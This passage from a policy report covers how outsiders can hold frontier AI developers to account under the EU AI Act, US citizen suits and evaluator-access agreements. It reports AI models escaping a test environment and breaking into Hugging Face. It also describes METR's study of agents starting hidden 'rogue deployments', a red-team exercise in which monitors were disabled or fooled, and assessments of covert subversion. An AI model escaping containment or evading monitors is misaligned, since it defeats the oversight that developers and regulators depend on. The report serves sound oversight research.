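- demand documents and information from the developer;
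- evaluate the model, or have independent experts do so, if the documents are not enough to establish compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk;
- require the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can also fine the developer or put the model in the category with extra duties. But the Act says only that it "may" use its powers after an alert. It is required only to make a decision, and if it decides to do nothing, it closes the alert. The regulation does not require it to explain why, although it must explain a refusal to request documents. Alerts are also not on the regulation's list of things the secretariat must publish. The Office could therefore close an alert without the public learning that the panel had sent it, and confidentiality rules would limit what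 panel members could say about it.

The panel has standing in the sense used here but, like an auditor, it cannot act alone when the regulator declines its advice.

### The advisory forum

Public interest groups have a place on the Act's advisory forum. The European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum* lists 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applicants in civil society, academia and industry. Five permanent members join them: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, and three standards bodies. Members serve two-year terms, renewable once, and elect the co-chairs. They give opinions when the Commission or the AI Board requests them, so membership gives them a right to be consulted.

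The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests on its advisory forum. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) reports that only 36 members, about a fifth, are registered as nonprofits. ECNL, a centre for nonprofit law, has its own representative on the forum and wants a stronger voice for groups like itself. At that share, campaigners would need many allies to carry a vote. Business does not necessarily have a majority, though, because academics can also count as non-commercial.

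Delay has done more damage so far. The Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the forum's members. In April 2026 more than 35 organisations and researchers called on the AI Office to speed up and complained that the process was opaque (Statewatch, *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*). The forum first met on 19 June. By then, as ECNL points out, it had missed the chance to give structured advice on several guidelines and on a package of amendments to the Act. In early July it still had no co-chairs or rules of procedure. It is too soon to call the forum a failure, but it did little to hold anyone to account in its first summer.

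### Complaints and collective actions

Businesses have the clearest right to complain about a developer. *Article 89* lets a downstream provider, a company that builds an AI system on a model, complain that the model's developer has broken the Act. The complaint must identify the relevant facts and provisions. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July and covers everything from technical documentation to the assessment of systemic risks. The Commission promises to examine the information and to tell complainants if they are ineligible, but sets no deadline for deciding whether the developer broke the rules.

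There is a case for starting with these companies, because they receive technical documents from the developer and know how its model behaves in use. But their commercial interest is in a model that works and stays available. A company that depends on a developer for its main product also has good reason not to report that developer, and the Commission does not accept anonymous complaints through this channel.

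Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, usually a national regulator. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not require it to investigate or decide the individual case.

Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus changed where some of these complaints go. They were published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and took effect three days later. They made the AI Office the only supervisor of many AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include systems for law enforcement and border control, and the Office also gained new powers of investigation (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*). BEUC, the European consumer federation, supported a stronger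 AI Office in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) but warned that "One bottleneck should not replace another."

The Office now has a complaint form for the systems it supervises. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that public interest organisations can use it. However, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* says not to use the form for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model developers. A nonprofit can therefore complain that a developer's chatbot does not tell people they are talking to a machine, but not that the developer failed to test the model behind it. The amendments gave outsiders this new way to complain about products and kept both the panel's alerts and downstream providers' right to complain.

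Consumer bodies may be able to go to court instead. The AI Act amended the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions, which lets consumer organisations approved by a member state sue companies on behalf of many people. They can seek compensation or an order to stop a breach. For an order, they need not prove that anyone has lost money, but they must show that the breach harms, or may harm, consumers' collective interests. That would be easy to show for a chatbot that manipulates its users, and harder for a developer's failure to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. A developer would also probably argue that a national court should not rule on duties that only the Commission can enforce. Until a court decides the point, this route is promising for complaints about products but speculative for complaints about models.

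### The first months of enforcement

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests included additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

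More seriously, OpenAI had confirmed in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese business news service Yicai that Benifei, the European Parliament negotiator, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was time for developers to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes his reminder that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission asked questions first and then publicly mentioned its strongest sanction, which is roughly the sequence recommended in responsive regulation.

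The panel held a special meeting with the responsible commissioner on 9 October. It then supplied questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. The Commission did not say in that announcement whether panel members would see the answers.

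The same announcement, dated 25 November, mentions no qualified alert, and there was no public sign of one by early December. The Commission also does not appear to have fined a developer or ordered one to change a model. The absence of an alert is a weak criticism, since the Office was already investigating the most obvious candidates with the panel's help. The alert will be properly tested when the panel has a concern that the Office does not share.

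Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could therefore argue that an unreleased model was outside the Act when it escaped. If that is right, the panel could not issue an alert about it either.

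### Where a nonprofit's complaint stops

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons before releasing it. It then releases a model in Europe, and its published report shows that it skipped the test. A nonprofit notices and complains. The developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which commits it to following its framework, and the Commission has said that its oversight of signatories will focus on whether they follow the Code. The complaint therefore concerns something the AI Office is already supposed to be monitoring.

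The nonprofit first tries the Office's general complaint form, which excludes breaches of developers' duties for their models. The downstream channel covers those breaches, but the nonprofit has not built anything on the model. It could look for a company willing to complain, or perhaps release a small chatbot of its own to qualify. The chatbot might be enough because the Act's definition requires integrating a model into a system and sets no minimum size, but nobody knows whether the Commission would accept it.

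Next, the nonprofit writes to its national authority. The Future of Life Institute argues that Article 85 may also cover breaches by model developers, since it refers to any infringement of the Act. The authority could then ask the Commission to use its powers, but only where the authority needs this help for its own work. The recent amendments probably narrow this path, because national authorities no longer supervise many of the products that developers build on their own models. The authority would therefore need a connection to another company's product. It would also need to be operating, and by March 2026 only eight member states had named their single point of contact to the Commission, according to 高.

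The nonprofit's last option is the scientific panel, whose members may read its letter but don't have to reply. Three interested members can seek a hearing, and 20 can support a request for the developer's records. To issue an alert, members would have to suspect that the model poses a concrete risk. A broken promise is not enough by itself, and the risk is hard to establish when the test that would have measured it is missing. Even if 31 members vote for an alert, the AI Office can close it.

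The AI Office can therefore let the nonprofit's complaint drop without formally rejecting it, because it may pursue the complaint but does not have to. The Office might well act on a good letter, and would be more likely to act on an embarrassing one copied to journalists. But if it preferred to stay on good terms with the developer, the nonprofit could not force it to say whether the developer had broken the rules.

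### How far this falls short of tripartism

The Act gives outsiders only a small part of a guardian's three powers. Up to three panel members may see a developer's documents for a particular task if the Office agrees, but nonprofits have no right to see any. The forum gives nonprofits a limited role in general discussions, but not in the Office's dealings with any one company. Developers that signed the Code have their own taskforce, which has met at least four times. No outsider can impose or demand a penalty, and consumer bodies' right to sue may not cover the duties that matter most for dangerous models.

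The EU could open the complaint channel for downstream providers to public interest groups on the same terms, and require the AI Office to give reasons when it closes a complaint or an alert. Trivial complaints could overwhelm a new office with few staff, which is a reasonable ground for keeping nonprofits at a distance, but the channel already requires a complaint to set out facts and identify the rule that the developer broke. With these changes, a nonprofit that complained about a skipped test would get an answer. The changes would not help with a test that the developer ran badly but described well, because the nonprofit would still see only what the developer had published.

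## Citizen suits and private rights of action

American environmental law lets outsiders bypass a regulator that ignores them. In a citizen suit, a private person enforces a public statute against a violator. Citizen suits come closer than anything in the EU's AI Act to the power to prosecute that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted guardians to have. Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law lets outsiders sue over a developer's safety duties, so outsiders have used older laws on pollution, unfair business practices and competition.

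### Kinds of private lawsuit

Suppose a developer skips a safety test that the law requires. In a citizen suit, a nonprofit would ask a court to order the test and impose a penalty, paid to the government. The developer's duty to run the test is owed to everyone, and the nonprofit would recover at most its legal costs.

A private right of action lets people sue over their own injuries. If criminals used the untested model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital might claim damages and keep them. But it would have little reason to care whether the developer tested its next model, and it might accept a confidential settlement.

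A private person can also sue on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery, in what is called a qui tam suit. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who shows that a company defrauded the government can receive 15–30% of the money recovered. This could apply to a developer that lied about its tests to win a federal contract, but not to one that misled only the public. The government can end the case even if the person who brought it objects, so a captured government could protect the developer.

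### How a citizen suit works

The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act set the pattern in the early 1970s. The steps are similar under both:

1. A group identifies a breach of a specific limit or permit. Under the Clean Water Act, it can often use the company's own reports of its discharges, which are public.
2. The group notifies the company, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and usually waits 60 days.
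3. The company can use that time to comply, and the government can use it to sue. If the government is already pursuing its own court case diligently, the group cannot start another, though it can generally join the government's.
4. Otherwise the group sues. The court can order the company to comply and impose a penalty for each day of violation, payable to the US Treasury.
5. If the group succeeds, the court can make the company pay its lawyers and expert witnesses.

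The diligence requirement guards against friendly prosecutions. In 1992 Friends of the Earth notified Laidlaw that it intended to sue because the company's South Carolina plant was putting too much mercury into a river. Laidlaw asked the state to sue first. The company's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the two sides settled for $100,000 on the last day of the waiting period. A federal court found that the state had not prosecuted diligently and let the group's case proceed.

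In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that citizens cannot sue under the Clean Water Act over violations that are wholly in the past. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that released a model without a required test and ran the test months later might escape suit. Since 1990 the Clean Air Act has allowed suits over past violations that were repeated, but a similar provision might not cover a skipped test, which may happen only once per model.

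### The suit over xAI's turbines

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing xAI, now part of SpaceX, under the Clean Air Act. It filed the suit in April, alleging that xAI and a subsidiary installed at least 27 turbines without permits in Southaven, Mississippi, to power the Colossus 2 data centre across the state line in Memphis. The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). At that rate, a single violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million.

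Mississippi's regulator told xAI in July 2025 that it needed no permits, because the turbines sat on trailers and would each stay for less than 12 months. The EPA brought no case either. The regulator may simply have misread the law, but the NAACP does not have to prove regulatory capture, only that xAI needed permits.

The federal government then tried to stop the suit. Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reports the Justice Department's argument that the turbines supported xAI's Grok system, which a Pentagon official called vital to national security. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could join the case but could not end it. She wrote that state or federal officials can block a citizen suit only by starting their own case and pursuing it diligently. Four days later the department filed a claim against the NAACP,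 asking the judge to declare that the suit could not continue over the government's objection.

On 30 October Brown also denied xAI's request to dismiss the case. Stan reports that she held that the plant did not qualify for the exemption for mobile sources and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court. The ruling did not decide whether xAI had violated the Act, and the case continues.

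xAI had also argued that citizen suits are unconstitutional because they give private groups the president's power to enforce the law. Brown disagreed, since the groups sue in their own name over harm to themselves. ABC News' *A pillar of environmental enforcement is targeted* (2026) counted four pending federal cases that raise this argument. Legal experts told its reporter that opponents had a better chance than ever before the current Supreme Court. If they win, Congress probably could not create a citizen suit for AI with penalties payable to the Treasury. California probably still could under its own law, because the argument concerns the powers of the federal president.

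### Standing and the risk of catastrophe

Constitutional standing is a separate obstacle. To sue in federal court, a person must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a real and specific injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservationists had travelled abroad to see endangered animals and hoped to go back some day. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because, without definite plans to return, they faced no imminent injury. The Court added that Congress cannot let everyone sue merely because the government has failed to follow the law.

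The Supreme Court's 2000 decision in the Laidlaw case made standing easier to show. People who lived near the river had stopped swimming and fishing there because they feared the mercury. The Court accepted this as an injury, although the trial judge had found no proof of environmental harm. It also accepted penalties payable to the Treasury as a remedy, because they would deter further pollution.

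*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) was stricter about risk. A credit-reporting company had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could claim damages. The company had not sent the other 6,332 people's reports to anyone, and the Court held that the unrealised risk of its doing so was not enough for damages. People who face a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may still seek an order preventing the harm.

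Exposure to a small chance of catastrophe fits these rules badly. Suppose that skipping a test creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 1% of Americans. The average toll would be about 3,400 deaths a year, but each person's own risk would be only 1 in 100,000, and everybody would share it. A court could easily treat a lawsuit over that risk as a general complaint about public safety rather than a claim of injury to the person suing.

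Even a small risk of harm can be enough to give a group standing to sue. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington accepted a lifetime risk of about 1 in 200,000 of getting skin cancer because of a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would probably fall ill. With a pandemic, most likely no members would be harmed in any given year, but if any were, there would probably be thousands.

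Scientists could also estimate the cancer risk, whereas nobody can calculate how much a skipped test adds to the chance of a pandemic. The developer would point out that the harm depends on a criminal's decision and that the criminal could have used a competitor's model. Survivors of a pandemic would have a much better claim to standing, but their suit would come too late to prevent it.

State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing, so California's legislature could let any resident or qualified nonprofit sue a developer in state court for skipping a required test.

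### What the state laws allow

Earlier bills in California and New York also left enforcement of the main safety duties to the attorney general, but their maximum penalties were much larger than those in the final laws:

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Who may sue over safety duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, then 30% for later violations | Attorney general |
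| California's SB 53 (in force) | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | Attorney general |
| RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general |

SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum penalty for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. Its author had weakened it, partly at Anthropic's request, so that the state could seek these penalties only after a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat. Anthropic had argued that the state should hold companies responsible for results rather than police their precautions in advance. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, saying its focus on the largest models could give the public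 a false sense of security.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. New York's amendments dropped a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

SB 53 contains one private right of action, for whistleblowers whose rights a developer violates, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Otherwise, only the attorney general can recover the law's penalties. That restriction might still let a private group use California's unfair competition law to seek a court order requiring a developer to follow its framework, because courts have allowed such claims to rest on breaches of other statutes. No court appears to have decided this.

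Businesses understandably oppose private enforcement, because it can expose them to very large damages. Illinois gave people a private right of action over the misuse of fingerprints and other biometric data, with damages of at least $1,000 per violation. In 2023 the state's highest court ruled that each scan could count as a separate violation. The restaurant chain White Castle, which had scanned about 9,500 employees, said it could owe more than $17 billion. Legislators limited each person to one recovery the following year.

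### The Midas Project's allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, objected to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The model was the first OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. At that risk level, OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

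OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. It also said it had no definitive way to measure this independence. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have settled the wording before the release, and that an earlier, less advanced model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently.

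OpenAI's reading may be right, but the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the test that decided whether it applied. A citizen suit would have let the Midas Project ask a judge to decide. Instead, the group had to rely on the attorney general, whose office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office does not appear to have since announced a finding on the allegation.

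The attorney general, Rob Bonta, was building up his office's expertise in AI in February, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He opened a formal investigation after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. He served a subpoena on the company in late September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, California Attorney General's Office, 2026) and sued it in mid-November.

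According to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), the suit accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state also calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). A break-in that made headlines around the world led to a lawsuit in four months, while a dispute over missing safeguards, with no known victims, had received no public answer after almost ten months.

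### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The four are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

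Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own statements. It cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go very badly, and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. The nonprofits argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their models and no realistic plan for preventing further harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint names five practices as unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and self-improving AI. At the time of that article, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. No ruling had been reported by early December.

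Suing in state court avoids the federal rules on standing, but California has its own. Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under the state's unfair competition law must have lost money or property because of the challenged practice. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a medical association could meet this requirement because it had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The nonprofits could make a similar argument about their work on AI.

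The remedy the nonprofits want is a bigger difficulty. California judges can decline to issue an order under this law if it would require them to set complex economic policy. An order halting frontier development at five companies would set such policy on an enormous scale. A judge could more easily require a specific safeguard, such as closer monitoring of models during tests, if the nonprofits proved that its absence was unlawful or unfair.

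### The subscribers' suit

Private suits can also discourage safety measures. In September 2026, paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the AI business that includes xAI. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the subscribers' claim that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, at their customers' expense. The subscribers cite, among other evidence, public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders. No ruling had been reported by early December.

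A competition-law claim against AI developers looks weak if it rests mainly on public statements. To find an illegal agreement between competitors, courts require more than evidence that several executives said similar things. Competition law also generally protects companies that ask the government to impose a rule on all of them. But a private agreement to delay new models would be much riskier, even if the companies made it purely for safety. A customer who proves that an illegal agreement cost them money can recover three times the loss, plus legal fees.

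Even a weak claim may make lawyers cautious about what their companies discuss. The White House Accord commits its signatories to meet regularly on safety standards, and a plaintiff would want to examine those meetings. The rules on standing also favour the subscribers, because a customer who paid for a worse product has an ordinary financial injury, while a person who fears a catastrophe will struggle to show any injury.

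### Whether citizen suits would help

Citizen suits have had clear successes in environmental law. ABC News credits them with ensuring that lead pipes were removed in Flint, Michigan, after its water crisis, and with winning millions of dollars from heavily polluting oil and gas operations. The suits also put pressure on officials, who know that someone else may bring a case they ignore. But Grant and Grooms found fewer inspections near watershed groups, which suggests that officials might instead leave the work to outsiders.

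Opponents of citizen suits can point to Springfield, a Tennessee town of about 19,000 people. ABC News reports that Tennessee Riverkeeper sued the town for letting too much sewage flow into a creek, the group's thirty-first Clean Water Act suit since 2010. The town's lawyers, from the Pacific Legal Foundation, say that unelected activists have repeatedly forced others to spend money defending themselves. About two suits a year is not many, and the count doesn't show whether the defendants had broken the law. But a small town may settle a weak case because winning would cost more than settling.

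Financial rewards for plaintiffs make nuisance suits more likely. California's Proposition 65 requires warnings about dangerous chemicals in products and gives private enforcers a quarter of any penalty. Businesses often settle these cases quickly, and most of the settlement money has typically gone to lawyers. Under the federal environmental laws, penalties go to the Treasury, which reduces this incentive, though a lawyer can still sue mainly for the fees. Frontier developers can afford to defend themselves, so nuisance suits would be a greater danger to small companies that a badly drafted law also covered.

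SB 53 already gives developers' lawyers a reason to weaken the promises in safety frameworks, and letting nonprofits sue would give them another, which would be an unusual form of overdeterrence. Legislators would therefore need to set minimum tests and safeguards in the law itself before letting outsiders enforce it. The penalties could stay modest, since an order to run a test is worth more to the public than a fine the company would barely notice.

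Judges often interpret ambiguous documents, so a dispute over the wording of OpenAI's framework would be familiar to them. Deciding whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for long periods would be much harder, since OpenAI itself had no settled way to measure this. A court could appoint its own expert or ask the regulator for advice, but an early citizen suit would be safer if it covered only duties that a developer has clearly either met or not, such as running a required test before release.

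Such a law would require 60 days' notice, send penalties to the state and let the attorney general take over by prosecuting diligently, which would keep most of the safeguards in the environmental model. It would also give outsiders a chance to see evidence, because plaintiffs can usually demand relevant internal documents once a case gets past the early motions, though a judge may order them to keep trade secrets and dangerous technical details confidential. But plaintiffs need enough evidence to start the case, and the clearest evidence of a skipped or botched test is often inside the company.

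## What outside evaluators are allowed to see and publish

Several frontier developers now let outside evaluators see some of their internal evidence. They grant this access by contract, so each developer decides what its evaluators may see and usually has a say in what they may publish.

### Four kinds of access

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a developer would notice one of its AI agents copying company secrets. If she has access to the model, she can give it a chance to copy secrets and watch what it does. If she has access to internal records, she can check the monitoring logs to see whether anyone followed up on the alarms. Staff can tell her things the logs don't show, such as that a team switched the monitor off for two weeks because it slowed their work. Her freedom to publish determines whether anyone else outside the company finds out.

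Evaluators can have one kind of access without the others. A member of the public with an ordinary account can publish anything about a chatbot but sees nothing of the system behind it, while an employee sees a great deal but can publish almost none of it. Access to the model also varies, from a version with safeguards on and its reasoning hidden to one without safeguards whose reasoning can be read step by step. Even a careful test may not cover the product that customers get. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, could not verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

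### What evaluators ask for

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how far an auditor had to take the company's word:

- **Level 1:** The auditor mostly examines a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. Brundage and colleagues regarded this as the best practice in AI at the start of 2026, and want it as the baseline for all frontier AI.
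- **Level 2:** The auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole. This is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4:** The auditor takes still less for granted, and at level 4 could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither level is feasible yet.

A clean result at the lower levels is therefore reliable only if the company has disclosed everything relevant. A company could hand over genuine logs from one monitoring system without mentioning another, and the auditor might not find out.

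Brundage and colleagues would let auditors interview staff and see model internals, training processes, governance records and how the company allocates its computing power. Some members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, since a new model or a change of settings can make a finding misleading within days.

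The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published a shorter list on 18 September 2026. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent. They control their own text and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them and never makes payment depend on the findings.
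2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and speak directly to the board. The developer can redact only through a process with a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety.
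4. The developer cannot retaliate against unflattering conclusions, for example by suing, and evaluators can count on keeping their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

The forum wants someone to standardise and enforce conditions like these, and points to AEF-1, a set of terms that a few evaluators have already adopted. These evaluators include METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses frontier models; SecureBio, which works on biological risks; and Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave. A shared standard makes it harder for a developer to negotiate weaker terms with each evaluator separately, but it binds only those who adopt it.

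Some of the people behind both documents work for organisations that would conduct the evaluations, so they have an interest in more access. Even so, the letter's exception for intellectual property is large, because a company can apply that term to much of what it knows about its own models.

### From testing models to assessing companies

Outside evaluators at first tested single models shortly before release. OpenAI says it has supported such tests since GPT-4, and it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that o3's testers had received early versions as well as the final launch candidates.

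Brief tests are still common. METR (2026) had ten working days to test Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. For Claude Mythos 5.1, also released in September, METR (2026) relied mostly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

Ten days may be enough to learn roughly what a model can do, but not how the company uses it internally or whether anyone would notice if it misbehaved there. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release, which makes a test at release too late for some risks.

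METR next examined a company's own argument that its models were safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the redacted and the unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report. METR (2026) reviewed a later report, from February 2026, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic then agreed to revise the text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that METR saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. That review did not examine whether Anthropic had been right to leave evidence out.

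The biggest change came with METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission.

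METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a very small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

One exercise shows what an evaluator can learn by working inside a developer that it could not learn by sending questions to the model from outside. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming, roughly the equivalent of a model's visible reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very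 hard to beat.

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR could say that there were no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. Giving that assurance became harder as METR saw more information.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September.

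Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers and desks. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company cannot veto their reports, though it can require redactions. Anthropic likened the team to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, since a bank cannot end its examiners' visit or edit their report. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

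OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and gave them narrower tasks:

- Apollo Research, a safety lab that studies deception by AI models, will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. It has also provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring.
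- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its work closer to consulting than to oversight.
- Transluce is the fourth. OpenAI describes the initial assessments as a whole as focused on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

Anthropic's terms for METR and OpenAI's terms for Apollo differ from each other, and both differ from what the forum asked for:

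| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | AI Evaluator Forum's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Internal tools and systems, with access close to that of the company's risk assessors | Selected models, data and records that bear on four claims about subversion | Whatever senior staff doing comparable work can see |
| **Duration** | 11 weeks for the assessment published in November | Four months | None specified |
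| **Redaction** | Any non-public information, in the November assessment | Confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Only to protect five listed interests |
| **Delay** | No veto over publication | OpenAI may request a delay | Redaction process must have a time limit |
| **Staff conversations** | Subject to the same redaction right as other non-public information | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof to publish | Candid one-to-one conversations |

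Apollo's narrower scope has the advantage that its questions are specific enough that they can get definite answers. Its four claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will also publish a list of questions it could not assess. But OpenAI had to agree to the questions, and METR's study of the largest training run will not cover problems that arose only in a smaller run.

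The rule on staff conversations is the most restrictive part of Apollo's agreement. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for two weeks, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, perhaps in the logs. OpenAI has a reasonable case for the rule, since an employee may be mistaken, and people talk more freely when their words won't be published. But without independent proof, OpenAI decides whether the public hears about the monitor. Apollo's main protection is that it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

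Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI chose good partners and deserves some credit for acting voluntarily, but that it has not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which is less than an employee's access. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

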